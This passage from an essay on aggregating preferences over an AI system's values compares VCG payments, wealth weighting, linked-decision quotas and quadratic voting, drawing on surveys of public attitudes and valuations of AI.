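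*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent opposed it outright, and most of these opponents said that neither its consequences nor its scale would change their view. The researchers later invited participants back, after 75 days in one case and 573 in another, for a task in which AI could help them. People whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42 per cent less, so their objections affected their behaviour as well as their survey answers.

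VCG has no good way to record a protected value. Suppose a woman has $20,000 and would not accept any amount of money to let weapons choose their own targets. If the operator asks what she would pay to prevent it, she can offer at most $20,000, and an arms company can outbid her. If the operator asks what she would accept to allow it, her answer is infinite, so she blocks the decision alone. If two people held opposite protected values, both totals would be infinite and the operator could not compare them.

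But the refusals may be less absolute than they sound. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compares two methods of measuring preferences and finds the earlier insensitivity to quantity with only one of them. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators sometimes claim protected values as a ploy, although people who express them in surveys don't seem to be merely posturing. An operator who gave a veto to anyone claiming a protected value would give people a reason to claim one falsely.

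### What a payment does to moral restraint

Introducing money can also change what people want. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When the interviewers added that the government would pay every resident, support fell to 24.6 per cent. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini later studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

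The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service, and a VCG charge encourages firms to think the same way. Without payments, the firms might hesitate to push for a permissive assistant that harms the hospital. Once they are billed for the hospital's loss, they may feel free to push for it. That does no damage if the bill covers all the harm, but it leaves out harm to patients, pupils and anyone else who isn't a stakeholder. The firms' moral restraint may have been the only thing protecting those people.

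Neither study was about AI or VCG, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies here. The effect seems more likely when citizens decide on an AI system's values than when companies negotiate over a supplier.

### What recent surveys about AI measure

Some recent surveys estimate the dollar value of access to AI, and others ask how strictly governments should regulate it, but the answers are hard to combine. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a payment. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that users would want a median of about $11 and a mean of $124.50.

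The large difference between those figures matters for any rule that adds up values, because a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. Twelve per cent of users refused even $500, and the estimate counts nothing above that amount. The curve Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted falls so slowly that the average would grow without limit as the cap rose. An operator would also have to choose where to cut off extreme answers, and that choice could decide the outcome.

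Income was only weakly related to these valuations, but this is limited evidence against the objection about wealth. The valuations measured what payment people would accept, and people don't need savings to turn down an offer. The payments were also hypothetical.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports a real-money experiment in which 993 American parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child. Parents whose figure exceeded a randomly drawn sum got the subscription, and the others got that sum. Since a parent's figure didn't affect the sum, answering honestly was the best choice, as in Vickrey's auction. Parents would pay over 60 per cent more when 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 per cent did.

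Some of the parents also read that students in a field experiment had scored almost 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning after relying on AI. Reading this didn't change what they would pay. But 57 per cent of them said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the parents who hadn't read it. Many parents evidently feared that their child would fall behind the rest.

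An operator who estimated values from purchases would conclude that these parents wanted more AI in education, even though over half of the informed group wanted none. VCG can avoid this error, but only if the operator asks people what each outcome would be worth to them if it applied to everyone, instead of relying on sales figures.

Prices can also fail to measure wishes that embarrass people. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, surveyed 1,989 Americans about five uses of chatbots, from administrative help to romance. Offering a chatbot free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance. Respondents also thought other people were more interested than they themselves were, especially in the least appealing uses. This suggests that stigma reduces the interest people admit to, and that a lower price can't remove that stigma.

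Surveys about AI policy tend to ask people to choose between policies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed people in seven countries pairs of proposals that differed in their purpose, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People generally preferred safety to innovation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. An operator couldn't calculate a VCG payment from either result, because they show which option people prefer but not how much money it is worth to them.

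Economists can instead infer a price from other decisions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would then be worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. Many people couldn't pay that, so they would report far less to an operator. Governments apply the official figure to everyone as an average, so they already avoid adding up what each person could afford when lives are at stake.

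### Weighting reports by wealth

An operator could try to correct for wealth by giving poorer people more weight. In the opening example, a weight of 50 for the poorer person makes the two reports count equally. If the poorer person would pay $300 for B instead of $200, B wins by 15,000 to 10,000 after weighting. The payment formula for affine maximizers divides the richer person's $10,000 loss by 50, so the poorer person pays $200. To get C, the richer person would have had to pay $15,000.

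As with any weights, honesty remains a dominant strategy only if the operator sets them without using the reports, for example from last year's tax records. But tax records can mislead, since a hospital that treats poor patients may own valuable buildings and so receive a low weight.

Weights also bring back the waste that defenders of dollar totals object to. B is worth $300 to one person and C is worth $10,000 to the other, richer person, so both would be better off with C and a $1,000 payment from the richer person to the poorer one than with B. The richer person could offer that payment in return for a report of zero. Whether the operator should regret losing this bargain depends on whether it thinks people should be able to buy influence over an AI system. Data on people's choices can't settle that question, or show that 1 per cent of a large fortune is the same sacrifice as 1 per cent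 of a small one.

### Equal credits and linked decisions

Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the effect of wealth. But if the credits have no other use, a VCG charge in credits deters nobody from exaggerating. The hospital would spend all 100 of its credits to get A instead of B, since any it kept would be worthless. Everyone would report the maximum for their favourite, and the operator would again learn nothing about how much they cared.

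Credits gain value when people can use them on other decisions. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how to link decisions without prices, by limiting how often people may report each preference. In its example, two people choose between a and b. For each person, the value of b relative to a is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. With a single decision, both would always claim to feel strongly, so the operator can do no better than take a vote and toss a coin if they disagree. This method picks the worse option one time in eight.

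Now suppose they face many such decisions, and each person must report each of the four values on a quarter of them, so nobody can claim to feel strongly about everything. For each decision, the operator picks the option with the higher reported total, tossing a coin to break ties.

If someone values b at 2 in one decision and at 1 in another, and the quota rules out reporting 2 both times, they do best to report 2 in the decision that matters more to them. When the other person's reports are equally likely to be any of the four values, reporting 2 gives a 7/8 chance of getting b, and reporting 1 gives a 5/8 chance. The honest reports are therefore worth 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 on average, while swapping them is worth 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125.

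The quota forces people to lie when their true values don't occur in exactly the expected proportions. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of such lies approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and that every equilibrium then comes close to the intended result. With some adjustments, this holds for larger groups and for any rule that is Pareto efficient on average before people learn their values. Even coalitions can gain almost nothing. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened one bound in the argument, but the conclusion still holds.

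The theorem requires the decisions to be similar and unrelated, meaning that a person's values in one decision don't help predict their values in the next, and the outcome of one doesn't change how much they value another. The operator must also know how common each strength of preference is. Questions about one AI system would often not meet these conditions. A hospital that wants caution in medical answers probably wants it in legal answers too, and the value of a memory feature may depend on the privacy rules.

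Rationing removes the effect of wealth, but it also hides which participants have more at stake. If the operator gives both the same scale, a hospital for which all twenty decisions are vital gets the same quota as a firm that barely cares about any of them. The reports show only which issues matter most to each participant. The operator may want this equality when citizens are choosing how an AI system should treat them, but with three organisations of very different sizes, it could be a serious loss of information.

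### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy any number of votes at a rising price, with v votes costing v². Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, study it for choices between two options. Let g be what winning is worth to a voter compared with losing, and let p be the chance that one more vote changes the result. A small number of votes v then brings an expected gain of pgv. The voter keeps buying until the gain from a further vote, pg, equals its cost, 2v, so

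v = pg/2.

If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to the strength of people's preferences, and the option with the higher total value wins. Other prices don't have this property. The table assumes p = 0.01 and shows how many votes two people would buy.

| Price of v votes | Winning is worth $200 | Winning is worth $1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| v to the power of 1.5 | 1.8 | 44.4 | 25 |
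| v squared | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| v cubed | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Only a price that rises quadratically gives the true ratio of 5. A price that rises more slowly exaggerates strong preferences, and one that rises faster understates them.

Lalley and Weyl point out that p is not the same for everyone, so the simple argument isn't a proof. In their own analysis, they assume a large population whose values are independent draws from a known, bounded distribution, and a result that shifts gradually when the vote is close. If the two options have equal support on average, people buy votes almost in proportion to their values, and the loss of total value approaches zero as the population grows.

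If one option has more support on average, a single extreme opponent can overturn the majority. Most people still buy votes roughly in proportion to their values, but they buy so few that someone with nearly the strongest possible opposing view will buy enough to overcome the majority's lead. The lead stays near this size because many opponents would find a much smaller one worth overturning, and nobody would bother to buy votes if it were much larger. The chance that such an extremist exists is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the population, so the average loss still approaches zero as the population grows.

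These results guarantee honesty less strongly than VCG does. A voter has to guess p, and a group that wrongly believes the vote is close will buy too many votes. Voters do pay for every vote they buy, whether or not it changes the result, so two colluders can't cancel each other's bills with huge reports as they can under VCG. But votes still become far cheaper when they are spread among friends or fake accounts, as the blockchain estimates showed.

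Quadratic voting does not solve the problem of wealth either. In the opening example, the richer person would buy 50 times as many votes as the poorer one, the same ratio by which a VCG operator would weight their reports. The poorer person would be no better represented than under VCG, even though the richer one would pay 2,500 times as much.

Credits remove that advantage if people can spread them over several issues. Suppose each voter has 100 credits for two issues, and each vote is equally likely to change the result on either one. Someone whose stakes are 4 and 3 should buy 8 votes on the first issue and 6 on the second, which costs 64 + 36 credits. Someone whose stakes are 40 and 30 should buy exactly the same votes. As with Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas, the votes show each person's priorities but not that the second person has ten times as much at stake.

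### More than two options

Lalley and Weyl's guarantee doesn't extend automatically to a choice among A, B and C. The natural extension lets people buy votes for each option separately and picks the one with the most votes. But then a vote for an option is useful only if that option might tie for first place, which depends on what everyone expects.

Suppose there are thousands of hospitals, schools and firms, in equal numbers and with the same values as before, and they all believe that only A and C can win. Each hospital buys votes for A in proportion to the 50 it would gain if A won instead of C. The schools and firms buy votes for C in proportion to the 10 and 65 they would gain if C won instead of A. C beats A by 75 to 50. Nobody buys a vote for B, although it has the highest total value, so the belief that only A and C can win proves correct. Splitting the choice into a series of two-way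 votes would again give people a reason to lie in early rounds.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 American internet users to vote on four ways a model could improve its summaries of political videos. Each person used either quadratic or ordinary weighted voting, with tokens either divided equally or concentrated so that a fifth of the voters held 80 per cent of them. In all four conditions, participants gave the largest average share of their tokens, between 33 and 43 per cent, to adding more specific facts.

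Sharma and colleagues found that quadratic voting and equal tokens both improved people's opinion of the process. However, average satisfaction was between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5 in all four conditions, and highest for quadratic voting with unequal tokens. The experiment measured how people felt about the vote and didn't compare their votes with their true preferences. Participants also voted on only one decision, so they had no reason to save tokens.

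### Firms, advertisers and the public

Money is an acceptable measure when a decision mostly affects the participants' finances. If several firms share a model to answer customers' questions, the amount each would pay for a setting is close to the profit it expects from it. A firm that reports a higher value usually has more business at stake, and firms that lose out can negotiate compensation in the contract or leave. Their finance departments are also used to working with quantities. The measure gets worse as more of the effects fall on outsiders. A hospital's budget, for instance, may be a poor guide to how much a mistake would harm a patient.

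Money is a nearly ideal measure for comparing what advertisers want, because they buy influence to make money and already compete in auctions. But their bids don't reflect the interests of the user who reads the reply. A lender that earns $50 from an unsuitable loan can outbid a charity that offers free advice. An auction can therefore decide which advertiser gets a given space, but someone must decide separately how much advertisers may influence the reply. In Soumalias and colleagues' mechanism, τ controls that influence, so it must be chosen on grounds other than revenue.

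The argument for money is weakest when a public decides on an AI system's values. Differences in wealth are large, many people have never thought about the trade-offs in dollars, and some of the questions involve protected values. Researchers in this area mostly use methods that don't involve payments. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a language model trained to follow principles drawn from public input. That model showed less bias on one test than a model trained on the developer's standard principles, and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of such principles as an election in which the candidates are values and several can win.

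These methods lack the protection against lying that payments offer, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' median algorithm, which needs no payments, does not take into account how much people care. Letting people spread credits over many issues could recover some of that information for ordinary questions, such as how long answers should be or how much the system should remember. For uses that a large part of the public would reject no matter how much they were paid, the operator would do better to decide by law or an equal vote whether those uses belong on the list before anyone spends credits.
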